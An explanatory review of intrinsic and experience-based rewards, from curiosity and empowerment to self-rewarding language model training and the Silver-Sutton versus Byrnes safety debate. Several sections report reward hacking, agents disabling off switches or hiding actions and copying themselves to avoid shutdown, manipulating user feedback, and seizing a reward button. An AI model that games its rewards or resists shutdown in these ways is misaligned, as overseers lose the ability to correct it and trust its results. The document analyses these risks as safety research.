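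In simulations, DIAYN learned skills such as walking and jumping without being rewarded for those behaviors specifically. Its own reward depends on how well a discriminator can tell the skills apart, and with four skills it can't exceed ln 4, about 1.39. Once the discriminator can tell them apart reliably, the agent gains almost nothing by making the skills more different or more useful. A robot that learned to load a dishwasher and to break cups would score well on both, because the two behaviors are easy to distinguish.

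Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) created the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark to test which of these signals best prepares an agent for later tasks. Each agent first trains in a simulated body with only an intrinsic reward, then adapts to a task using a reward that people specify. The benchmark has twelve tasks across three bodies. In their tests, eight leading methods, including prediction error, RND and DIAYN, made progress on the benchmark but did not solve it.

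This is a fairer test of usefulness than counting the game points an agent collects by accident. It also shows that people still have to supply a reward to select and adapt the useful skills.

### Active inference and the question of reward

Active inference is a theory that began in neuroscience. It describes perception and action as parts of a single process, in which an agent tries to keep its observations in line with a probabilistic model. An active inference agent chooses between plans by comparing their expected free energy, and prefers plans with lower values. In one common form, the expected free energy of a plan is

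G = −E[log P(o)] − E[information gain]

P(o) gives higher probabilities to the observations the agent prefers. Information gain is how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state of the world.

For example, suppose a robot's preferred probabilities are 0.9 for a clean counter and 0.1 for a dirty one. If it wipes the counter with its hand, it expects a clean counter 80 percent of the time and learns nothing, so G is about 0.54. If it looks for a cloth first, it has time for only a quick wipe and expects a clean counter half the time. But it will find out which of two equally likely drawers holds the cloth, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. G is then about 1.20 − 0.69 = 0.51, which is lower, so the robot looks for the cloth. Once it knows where the cloth is, searching the drawers again would have a G of 1.20, because it would learn nothing new.

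The theory uses a single quantity for both exploring and pursuing a goal, so the designer doesn't have to invent a separate curiosity reward. Static doesn't attract the agent as long as its model treats the static as noise, because noise carries no information about the hidden state. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) argues that handling perception, learning, planning and control with one objective would also suit robots with limited time and power. De Vries supports this with theory and system design but presents no benchmark comparisons with existing methods.

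Some supporters also see active inference as a way to do without reward. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, describe it as an attempt to replace reward with preferences. One objection is that P(o) serves the same purpose as reward. For any reward function R(o), a designer can make P(o) proportional to e^R(o). Then log P(o) equals R(o) minus a constant, and the first part of G ranks plans exactly as expected reward would. The robot's preference of 0.9 to 0.1 is equivalent to a reward that is ln 9, about 2.20, higher for a clean counter.

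According to Torresan and colleagues, researchers who put active inference agents in standard reinforcement learning environments commonly treat the environment's reward as the observation the agent prefers. Kiefer, who is sympathetic to the theory, also accepts that the agent's preferences work much like a reward function in computer models.

Torresan and colleagues compared four ways of specifying preferences for an agent navigating a grid. Agents with intermediate goals along the route performed best overall but learned less about how their actions moved them. Designers face a similar tradeoff when they add shaping rewards.

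Kiefer replies that the theory does not require separate preferences. In some versions, the agent prefers whatever its model of the world predicts. This makes sense for an animal, whose model reflects the body temperature and food supply that have kept it alive. It is harder to see how this would help a robot's owner. If the robot's expectations came from a month in a filthy kitchen, it might act to keep the kitchen filthy. To avoid this, someone would have to choose its initial model or early experiences with the desired result in mind.

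Active inference offers a principled way to combine goals with exploration, but it doesn't remove the need to specify goals. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about the whole field. They argue that reinforcement learning lets an agent evaluate its own behaviour, but by standards that come from outside, through the reward function. In their view, intrinsic motivation and active inference make agents less dependent on outside standards, but no artificial agent yet gets its standards from its own need to maintain itself, as living things do.

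### Agents that choose their own goals

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent should choose its own reward function. At any time the agent has a goal, such as reaching a particular state, and gets a reward of 1 for achieving it. A higher-level rule, the subjective function, determines which goal the agent pursues next.

Gershman's suggested rule uses the agent's errors in predicting its own reward. At each step, this error is

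δ = R + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

where V̂ is the agent's current estimate of the return it will get. The agent picks the goal for which it expects the largest discounted sum of these errors. As with potential shaping, the terms in the middle of the sum cancel, which leaves

U = V − V̂

where V is the return the agent will really get. The rule therefore favours goals at which the agent will do better than it currently estimates.

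Suppose the robot estimates a return of 0.2 for reaching the top shelf but could achieve 0.7 with practice. This goal has a U of 0.5. The robot already opens the fridge well, so its estimate and the true value are both 0.9, and U is 0. U is also 0 for walking through a wall, because both values are 0. The robot therefore practises reaching for the shelf until its estimate rises to 0.7, when U falls to 0 and it moves on to another goal.

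Gershman's rule makes it harder for an agent that can choose its own rewards to choose something trivial and collect reward forever. An agent that made everything rewarding would soon learn to expect the reward, and U would fall to 0. If it learned slowly on purpose, to keep surprising itself, its returns would fall too.

Gershman supports the proposal with findings from psychology. In one experiment, children asked to fetch a pencil mostly took one within easy reach, while children invited to play tended to jump for a higher one. Other studies found that people prefer tasks at which they are improving. These results fit the rule, but they also fit ordinary learning progress. Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm and leaves open whether it would work with a very large number of goals.

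If the rule did work, the agent would pursue its goals efficiently, but the goals could be almost anything. One of Gershman's examples is a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. Another is addiction, in which people can plan skillfully to get a drug that harms them. The rule responds only to the agent's progress, so a designer who wanted useful goals would have to restrict the choices or add another standard.

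### What these rewards imply for people

None of these formulas contains a term for human welfare. People affect the reward only as something to predict, learn about or control. An agent trained on such a reward might treat people well, but only if doing so happened to produce more novelty or more options.

A curious agent can be drawn to danger. Once RND agents in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often began to interact with hazards, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations may stay novel because they are hard to reach and survive, so the agent has seen few of them. In a game, the agent loses a life at most, but a robot rewarded for reaching rare situations might linger around hot oil or a child on a stepladder.

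Curious agents playing games also learned to avoid dying, because a restart took them back to a familiar place. If shutting a robot down always returned it to the same charging station, the same reward could give it a reason to avoid shutdown. This is an extrapolation, since the agents in the games learned only to stay alive and could not interfere with the people running them.

The connection is more direct for empowerment. Suppose a robot's eight possible actions lead to eight different results, which gives it an empowerment of 3 bits. If its owner will switch it off half the time before it can act, its choice makes no difference in those cases, and its empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. Disabling the off switch would double that. Locking out someone who keeps undoing the robot's work would also raise its empowerment, since interference makes the results of its actions less reliable. A person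 who would reliably do any of eight things at the robot's signal would give it as much empowerment as a remote control with eight buttons.

An agent can have a reason to seek power under an ordinary reward too. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where the agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. But a robot rewarded for clean cups needs keys only to the cupboards that hold cups, while a robot rewarded for empowerment has a reason to get any key that gives it more control, even if it never uses the key.

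The evidence for this danger is mainly mathematical. The off-switch calculation follows from the definition of empowerment, but it assumes that the robot can foresee the switch being used and knows how to disable it. A robot that looked only a second ahead might see no benefit in disabling it. The theorems of Turner and colleagues describe optimal policies, which real training may not find. Experiments with empowerment and maximum occupancy have mostly used small simulated worlds. These can show that an agent keeps its options open, but not how a capable agent would treat people who limited its options.

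Rewarding an agent for keeping its options open can be useful. It can teach a robot to keep its battery charged, avoid dead ends and look after its tools. Some researchers have proposed instead rewarding an agent for the options it gives people. When the reward is for the agent's own control, a person's ability to stop the agent lowers that reward, so a designer who wants the agent to accept being stopped has to build that in separately.

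## Language models that reward their own confidence or agreement

Unlike curiosity rewards, most of the intrinsic rewards that researchers have tried on language models since 2025 make a model's most likely answers even more likely. Training on these rewards requires questions, but no answer key, human judges or expert answers like those RAL uses.

### Confidence as the reward

Intuitor rewards self-certainty, which rises as the model's probabilities for the next token become less equal. For an answer of n tokens and a vocabulary of V possible tokens,

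self-certainty = −(1/nV) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢ(j))

where pᵢ(j) is the probability the model gives to token j at position i.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* used this score instead of a verifier's result in GRPO, the algorithm that compares each attempt at a question with the average for that question. Training used 7,500 competition problems, with seven attempts at each. The table gives percentage scores for a 3B model from Alibaba's Qwen family. GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

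| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

Rewarding self-certainty produced about three quarters of the gain in mathematics that rewarding true answers did, and a larger gain in programming, which was not in the training data. A smaller model's score on MATH-500 rose from 9 to 53 percent, but part of that gain came from learning to write readable answers, since the model had started out answering chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense.

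The scores have to come from the current version of the model. When the researchers used a frozen copy of the original model to score the answers, the model in training learned by about step 100 to attach an extra, already solved problem to its answers. This raised the reward while accuracy collapsed.

### Agreement as the reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used a majority vote. The model answers the same question N times, a program extracts the final answers a₁ to a_N, and attempt i receives

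r = 1 if aᵢ is the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

In TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing the answers. The model generated 64 attempts at each question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. On MATH-500, TTRL performed nearly as well as training on the test's true answers.

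Voting can give mostly correct rewards even when the winning answer is wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the vote picked the right answer for only 37 percent of questions, yet 92 percent of the rewards matched what a verifier would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 17 give the most common answer, which is wrong, 5 give the right answer, and 78 give various other wrong answers. Those 78 correctly receive 0, so 78 percent of the rewards are right.

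Despite that figure, training makes only the 17 attempts with the same wrong answer more likely, and it makes the 5 correct ones less likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can gain votes round after round, and adds a tool that checks answers and can overturn the wrong one.

### Why the most popular answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this cycle ends. They start from a standard training objective:

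(average reward) − β × (divergence from a reference model)

The divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how much that counts. The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In a majority vote, r is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for the rest. If the most common answer has probability p, a full update changes this to

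p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In other words, each full update multiplies the answer's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β).

An answer that starts with 40 percent of the probability has odds of 0.67. If 1/β = 1, three full updates raise those odds to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.39, or probabilities of 64, 83 and 93 percent. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If it is wrong and the right answer starts with 30 percent, the right answer falls to about 18, 8 and 3 percent.

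The probability keeps rising because the current model becomes the new reference after every update. If the original model remained the reference and the reward stayed the same, the probability would settle at 64 percent.

He and colleagues proved that the most common answer's probability approaches 100 percent under two assumptions: the same answer must win every vote, and each update must make some minimum progress towards the ideal update. If every update reaches the ideal, the total probability of the other answers eventually shrinks to e^(−1/β) of its previous value with each update, or about 37 percent when β is 1. Real updates fall short of the ideal, so the process takes longer. They also extended the argument to most confidence-based rewards.

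They checked the assumptions by training on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per step. The most common answer never changed, and its share of the attempts rose from between 7 and 15 percent at the start to at least 98.5 percent after 50 steps. Their ordinary training runs used only eight attempts per question, so chance could sometimes change which answer was most common.

The theorem also treats each question in isolation, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one can change its answers to others. This may explain why single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B after TTRL were more accurate than the original model's majority vote on every benchmark Zuo and colleagues tried, a result that otherwise looks impossible.

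### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with a majority-voting reward matched or beat training on true answers on three competition tests, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned four settings across five intrinsic rewards, and nearly every version eventually got worse. Even the most stable version collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

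The rewards failed in three ways:

- **Gradual decline.** Self-certainty and majority voting lost accuracy slowly.
- **Very short answers.** One method rewarded the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores about 0.00003, so the model learned to write too little.
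- **Repetition.** Rewards for low average entropy led the model to pad its answers with repeated text, because repeated text is easy to predict.

To find out whether training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using an entropy reward instead of voting. They checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Training changed whether that answer was correct on only 3 of the 25 problems, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had favoured before training.

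Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for all 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. He and colleagues suggest that with so few problems, the model memorises particular answers without changing much elsewhere. Voting is therefore better suited to training on a small test set, as in TTRL, than on ever larger sets of questions.

In an extreme case, the model was trained on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. It grew more confident in its wrong answers, yet its scores on two competition tests still improved. It can't have learned this from correct labels, because it had almost none. Training must have changed something else, such as how the model approaches problems.

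A developer who watches only the reward won't notice a collapse, because the reward keeps rising. Detecting one requires at least some questions with known answers. Collapses are also hard to predict. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* noted that researchers still lacked a formal framework for determining when a model's own labels are reliable.

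### Results on other models and subjects

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested both rewards on Qwen and Llama models. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting brought lasting gains in mathematics and science to only one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved at science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its attempts converged on a single output.

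These results are much worse than Intuitor's, which included gains on Llama models and on OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Training length may explain part of the difference. Rahman and colleagues observed the failures in prolonged training, whereas Intuitor's run on programming problems stopped after 50 steps. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) also questions whether rewarding average self-certainty gives lasting gains. It proposes comparing the certainty of different attempts and using the comparisons selectively.

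Rahman and colleagues did get majority voting to work on Llama-3.2-3B by first training the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on solutions to 43,500 problems with the reasoning written out. This preparation failed when the solutions left out the reasoning. They had kept only solutions with correct final answers, so the model still depended on an answer check, but at an earlier stage of training.

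### Random rewards that seemed to work

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about which answers were right. The model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before this training.

| Training reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
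| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Majority-vote rewards beat random rewards by less than 6 points. A researcher who had tested only majority voting could easily have concluded that the model had learned mathematics from the agreement among its own answers. On Llama and OLMo models, the uninformative rewards mostly helped little or made the results worse.

Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits, even though they can't favour right answers. Before training, 65 percent of the Qwen model's solutions contained Python code. The model had no way to run the code, so it wrote down a predicted output. These solutions were right 61 percent of the time, far more often than solutions in words alone. Training on random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 96 percent. Making the model start each solution with a sentence about using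 Python raised its score to 64.4 percent without any training.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round. Suppose the limit is 20 percent. For a token with a probability of 0.05, the incentive to raise it ends at 0.06 and the incentive to lower it ends at 0.04. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72, but the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random pushes up and down therefore don't cancel out, and tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the gains depended on chance.

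Other researchers dispute this explanation, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the question open. One alternative is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Another alternative is that strong models in general can improve under random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the entropy of a model's output.

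The prompt matters too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, even though the rewards were random in both cases.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the more basic problem that the size of a gain depends on the starting score. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training. Reported starting scores vary a lot. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, Zuo and colleagues report 46.7 percent before training and Shao and colleagues report 49.4, while Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, report 64.2. If a method reached 64 percent, it would appear to gain about 17 points from the lowest of these starting scores but nothing from the highest.

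Agreement may still carry useful information. Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL raised Llama-3.1-8B from 48.6 to 63.7 percent on MATH-500, but Shao and colleagues retested TTRL and often found no gain outside the Qwen family. An improvement in a Qwen model is weak evidence for a reward unless it clearly exceeds the gain from random rewards under the same conditions. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such comparisons, along with tests on several model families. In Intuitor's experiments, random rewards caused a collapse, while self-certainty gave stable gains.

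### Inventing tasks that a program can check

Absolute Zero does without human-written questions as well as answers, but keeps an outside check. One language model both proposes tasks and solves them, as follows:

1. The model writes a short Python program and an input for it, or several new inputs for an earlier program.
2. Python runs the program and records the output. A filter rejects programs that fail, use banned packages or give different outputs when run twice.
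3. The model tries to supply a missing piece: the output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself.
4. Python checks the solution, and a correct one earns a reward of 1.
5. The model also earns a reward for proposing the task. This is 0 if its attempts at the task all succeed or all fail, and otherwise 1 minus the success rate.

Proposing a task that the model solves on 2 of 8 attempts earns a reward of 0.75, and proposing one that it solves on 7 of 8 earns 0.125. As with learning progress in classic curiosity research, tasks that are already mastered or still impossible earn nothing. Tasks that the model solves only occasionally earn the most.

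Unlike in a majority vote, an answer's popularity has no effect on its reward. With 1/β = 1, a correct answer that starts at 5 percent rises to about 13, 28 and then 51 percent over three full updates, even if a wrong answer starts at 40 percent. The correct answer can be rewarded only if the model sometimes produces it.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen coding model this way. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, although it practised only on its own programming tasks. Its overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. Three models trained on curated mathematics problems scored higher on mathematics, and the best of them scored 45.8.

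The starting model mattered here too. Llama-3.1-8B's overall average rose only from 16.0 to 19.2, compared with 20.5 after training on curated problems. Some of the Qwen model's larger gain may have come from strengthening behaviors it already had, as in the experiments with random rewards.

Python checks the answers but not the reasoning behind them. Zhao and colleagues report that the Llama model occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought, which they call an "uh-oh moment". Their reward scored only correctness and format, so it did not penalize this reasoning.

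He and colleagues tried an intermediate approach, in which the model checks its own solutions to Countdown number puzzles. Checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding a solution. This reward worked much better than one based on entropy. The self-checking reward's accuracy dropped around step 200, as the model learned to produce wrong solutions that passed its own checks, then partly recovered while the true success rate kept rising.

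### Which human contributions each method removes

| Method | No longer needed during training | Still supplied by people |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitor | Answers and tests | Questions |
| TTRL | Answers | Questions with short final answers that a program can compare |
| Absolute Zero | Questions and answers | Python, the three types of task, the instructions and the list of banned packages |

All three methods also depend on what the pretrained model has already learned. This seems to matter more for Intuitor and TTRL, because their rewards can only strengthen tendencies the model already has. They don't need correct answers for training, but somebody still needs a few to know when to stop training.

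Absolute Zero removes more of the recurring human work, and its reward doesn't become less accurate as the model changes. But like AlphaProof, it relies on a checker that people built, and it can practise only on tasks the checker can settle. Its checker, Python, can determine what a program outputs but not whether the program does something people want.

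## Rewards measured in the world and the dispute over their safety

Heart-rate monitors and language exams can roughly measure things that a Python program can't check, such as whether someone has become fitter or learned Spanish. David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to learn mainly from measurements like these. Their critics doubt that such agents would stay safe as they became more capable.

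### Judging advice by its results

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert scores a health assistant's advice or a scientific agent's proposed experiment before anyone has tried it. They argue that this usually limits how well an agent can perform, because the score reflects only how good the advice or experiment looks to the expert.

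They illustrate this with the history of science. An agent trained on expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's physics. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments. An agent that learns only to satisfy the experts of its day cannot discover that they are wrong.

The objection is only to human judgements made before the results of an action are known. The people who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip judged what it had already done, and a patient can report how much a headache hurts after taking medicine. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals also includes costs, error rates, sales, crop yields and energy use.

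Measuring a consequence, however, requires letting it happen. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) describes a panel discussion at which the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting an agent control the magnets that steer protons round the Large Hadron Collider. The agent could learn from experience what works, but one bad mistake would send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Another physicist, Kyle Cranmer, pointed out that even harmless experiments on physical systems take time and money, whereas AlphaGo could play extra games almost for free. Silver agreed that the method suits areas where mistakes are small and an agent can learn from them to avoid big ones.

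Results can also arrive late. A year-end exam gives one score for hundreds of lessons, which makes it hard to tell which lessons helped. Silver and Sutton suggest that the agent could learn a model of the world to predict results, such as how a user's heart rate would change if it recommended a local gym. Experience would then correct the predictions, but until it did, the agent would be relying on its own prejudgement.

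### A reward that adjusts to the user

Silver and Sutton accept that an agent pursuing one fixed measurement would not be a general-purpose assistant that people could steer. They sketch a scheme with two levels:

1. The user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and combines measurements into a single reward.
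3. The agent learns to maximise that reward.
4. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network so that the rewards it produces lead to more satisfaction.

In their fitness example, the measurements are heart rate, sleep and steps. Suppose the network initially gives 1 point per thousand steps and 1 point per hour of sleep, and subtracts 0.1 points for each beat per minute of resting heart rate above 60. On an ordinary day the user walks 6,000 steps, sleeps 7 hours and has a resting heart rate of 70, for a reward of 6 + 7 − 1 = 12. The agent discovers that if it persuades the user to walk at dawn, the user walks 10,000 steps and sleeps 5 hours, for a reward of 10 + 5 − 1 = 14.

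The user soon reports being exhausted, so the upper level raises the weight on sleep to 3. The ordinary day is now worth 26 and the day with a dawn walk 24, so the agent stops recommending dawn walks. A few complaints have changed what the agent learns from thousands of measurements, which is what Silver and Sutton mean when they argue that a little human data could support a lot of autonomous learning.

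People still make decisions at every stage:

| Part of the scheme | What a person still specifies in the fitness example |
|---|---|
| Goal | The request itself, and whether "fitness" means endurance, strength or something else |
| Measurements | Which sensors to connect, and what counts as a step or an hour of sleep |
| Reward network | Its design, and how it connects a new user's words to measurements before it has any feedback |
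| Feedback | What the user has to report, how often, and the reports themselves |
| Time | Whether next week's fitness matters as much as fitness in ten years |
| Permitted actions | Whether the agent may only give advice, or may also spend money and control devices |

In their other example, learning Spanish, the reward is the user's exam result, so it also depends on whoever writes the exam and decides what counts as knowing Spanish.

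### Ways to raise the score

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning agents that learn from experience. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the two-level scheme would not make such agents safe.

His first argument is that an agent could earn more reward on every measurement in the fitness example by doing something other than making the user fit. It could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to increase their hours of sleep. A very capable agent could force the user to exercise all day under threat of death and stop them from switching it off. If the goal were to learn Spanish over five years, the agent could steal money to pay for tutors and research, or bribe whoever runs the exam.

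Adjusting the weights does not fix the tracker. If shaking it registers 100,000 steps, those steps add 100 points at the original weight. Lowering the weight reduces the gain, but shaking still increases the reward at any weight above zero, and at zero the agent has no reason to encourage walking. Byrnes makes the same point about the whole scheme. As he understands it, the upper level chooses among possible reward functions, perhaps by setting 100 coefficients. He calls this set of choices "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a clever way of choosing doesn't help if all of the functions would lead a capable agent to behave dangerously.

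Byrnes acknowledges that he may have misunderstood the proposal, which is brief. A neural network could do more than set coefficients, such as learning to count steps only when the user's heart rate also rises. The agent would then have to fake both signals, which is harder but possible. Byrnes expects a long series of such repairs, each blocking the current trick but leaving the next best one open.

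User feedback seems a natural safeguard. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver discusses the well-known thought experiment in which an AI covers the world in paperclips because someone asked for as many as possible. He argues that if the system's overall goal were human well-being, people's distress would make it change course as soon as there were too many paperclips. He adds that this would take an enormous amount of research and that he does not claim to have the answers.

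Byrnes replies that the agent could force people to give good feedback, or alter them so that they showed less distress. The incentive depends on how designers build the scheme. An agent maximising the user's satisfaction reports gains by controlling the reports, while one maximising the current combination of steps, sleep and heart rate gains by preventing the user from changing the combination. A weak agent could do neither, and would get a bad rating and change its advice.

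### When fixing mistakes stops working

Developers already deal with flawed rewards routinely. They train an agent, watch what it does, turn it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or the environment, and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to keep working for a good while. For example, developers could fix the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners by rewarding it for passing markers along the course, or by removing the targets.

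He thinks it will fail once agents plan well enough to anticipate what their developers will do. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its developers to shut it down if they see what it is doing can hide its actions, or copy itself to another computer before they do. The agent doesn't need a special wish to survive, because being switched off would interfere with almost any goal.

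If this is right, a long record of successful repairs is weak evidence that the next one will work, since all the earlier agents were unable to plan around the repairs. There might be warnings, such as an agent that tries to deceive its developers and fails. But Byrnes worries that developers would treat such an attempt as an ordinary bug, train away the visible behaviour and think they had solved the problem.

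Even a correct reward would not settle whether an agent is safe, because an agent that plans ahead judges plans by its own learned estimate of future reward, which can differ from the actual reward. The CoinRun agent's estimate, for example, was highest near the end wall. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because of their present values, even though the drug would be highly rewarding. Some people even take medicine that blocks the reward. This seems admirable in a person, but an agent might likewise act to change or avoid its reward, which is a problem for a programmer who relies on the reward function to control it.

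### Social drives as a model for rewards

Byrnes thinks people's everyday experience with other intelligent agents is a misleading guide to how Silver and Sutton's agents would behave. People don't expect others to murder them for a small advantage, but in Byrnes's view this depends on something that Silver and Sutton's agents would lack.

Someone who sees a man queueing for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and may also learn what the man wants. This gives them no reason to queue unless they already want ice cream, and no reason to care whether the man gets any. Most people feel some pull to fit in with others and care about them, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives that he thinks more than 95 percent of people have. An agent rewarded for heart rate and exam results could understand people's feelings well and still treat them only as facts to use.

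Language models are a partial exception. Byrnes argued in 2025 that pretraining turns human text directly into human-like behaviour, so a model's apparent kindness is some evidence of a real tendency. He already saw more ruthless behaviour where developers had added reinforcement learning. An agent that learned only from experience would lack this source of human-like behaviour.

He proposes finding out how the human brain makes kindness and following norms rewarding in themselves, and using that as a model for reward design. He suspects that the brain computes these rewards partly from what a person is thinking, not only from what they do or what happens to them. Such a reward could distinguish helping a friend out of affection from helping in order to be repaid, even though the actions are identical. In software, the reward function would need some way to read the agent's plans.

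An earlier essay by Byrnes, *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), gives another reason to look at brains. It responds to a paper in which Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued that maximising a single reward could produce general intelligence. In a young bird learning to sing, the part of the brain that controls the song should get more reward when the song sounds better. But the part that decides how to spend the day should get more reward for practice when the song sounds worse, since a bad singer needs more practice. The brain uses a separate signal for each part. Byrnes suggests a similar design for an AI that designs solar panels and reports to its owner. If one reward for good panels trained everything, the AI might choose its words to manipulate the owner into helping with the panels. A separate reward for clear and honest communication would remove that incentive from the part that chooses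 the words.

Byrnes does not claim to have a working design. Neuroscientists don't know how the brain computes social rewards, and human drives also include spite and a desire for status, so designers would have to decide which ones to copy. People with all the usual drives have also done terrible things with power. Still, copying human social drives is a more specific research programme than asking an agent to support human well-being, because it starts from drives that at least sometimes lead people to care about others.

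### Does reward hacking limit itself?

One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that reward hacking makes an AI less useful as well as less safe. For example, an AI trained on flawed rewards to do research might write papers that look convincing but contain nothing true. If the commenter is right, the danger would be much smaller, because companies couldn't build extremely capable agents without first solving much of the reward problem, and the solution might carry over to alignment.

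Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about a reward button. A person tells an AI to earn a billion dollars, and presses the button only after the money has arrived and careful checks have found nothing wrong. The AI can't earn this reward with a plausible but useless plan. The person doesn't have to understand the business, just as anyone can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The AI would have to learn from very few rewards, but Byrnes expects any really powerful AI to manage that. The arrangement works until the AI can seize the button.

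The commenter replied that waiting for people to check results would remove most of the value of automation, and that it would be a hopeful sign if an agent could have seized the button for a year but didn't. Byrnes agreed with the second point. He also conceded that the button would not produce reliable alignment research, because the AI would learn to convince people, and intelligent people have long disagreed about which alignment arguments are correct. The commenter was more optimistic, arguing that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one.

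Experiments with simpler systems partly support both sides. Language models trained on their own confidence often became useless as their reward rose, as the commenter would expect, but the CoastRunners agent became very good at collecting points. Byrnes's reply is convincing for tasks whose results people can eventually check, many of which are profitable. It is less convincing about when an agent could seize the button or whether it would want to. No existing agent is similar enough to the one in his argument to test this, so his near-certainty that it would be ruthless seems too strong. Nobody has shown that the two-level scheme would prevent it, either.

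### Whether agents should have their own goals

The two-level scheme takes its goals from users. Sutton has separately argued that some AI systems need not serve human goals at all. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton, speaking at a 2023 conference, called it arrogant to presume that human objectives are the best ones and asked who would have the authority to choose them. Sutton thinks people and AI could live together despite having different goals, as people already do with each other. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars, but thought that others might be more like citizens than tools. He considered it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and suggested that they might eventually become humanity's successors.

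Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president on the same panel, agreed with much of this and added that smarter beings have almost never exterminated less smart ones in history. That is hard to reconcile with the many animal species that people have wiped out, often unintentionally.

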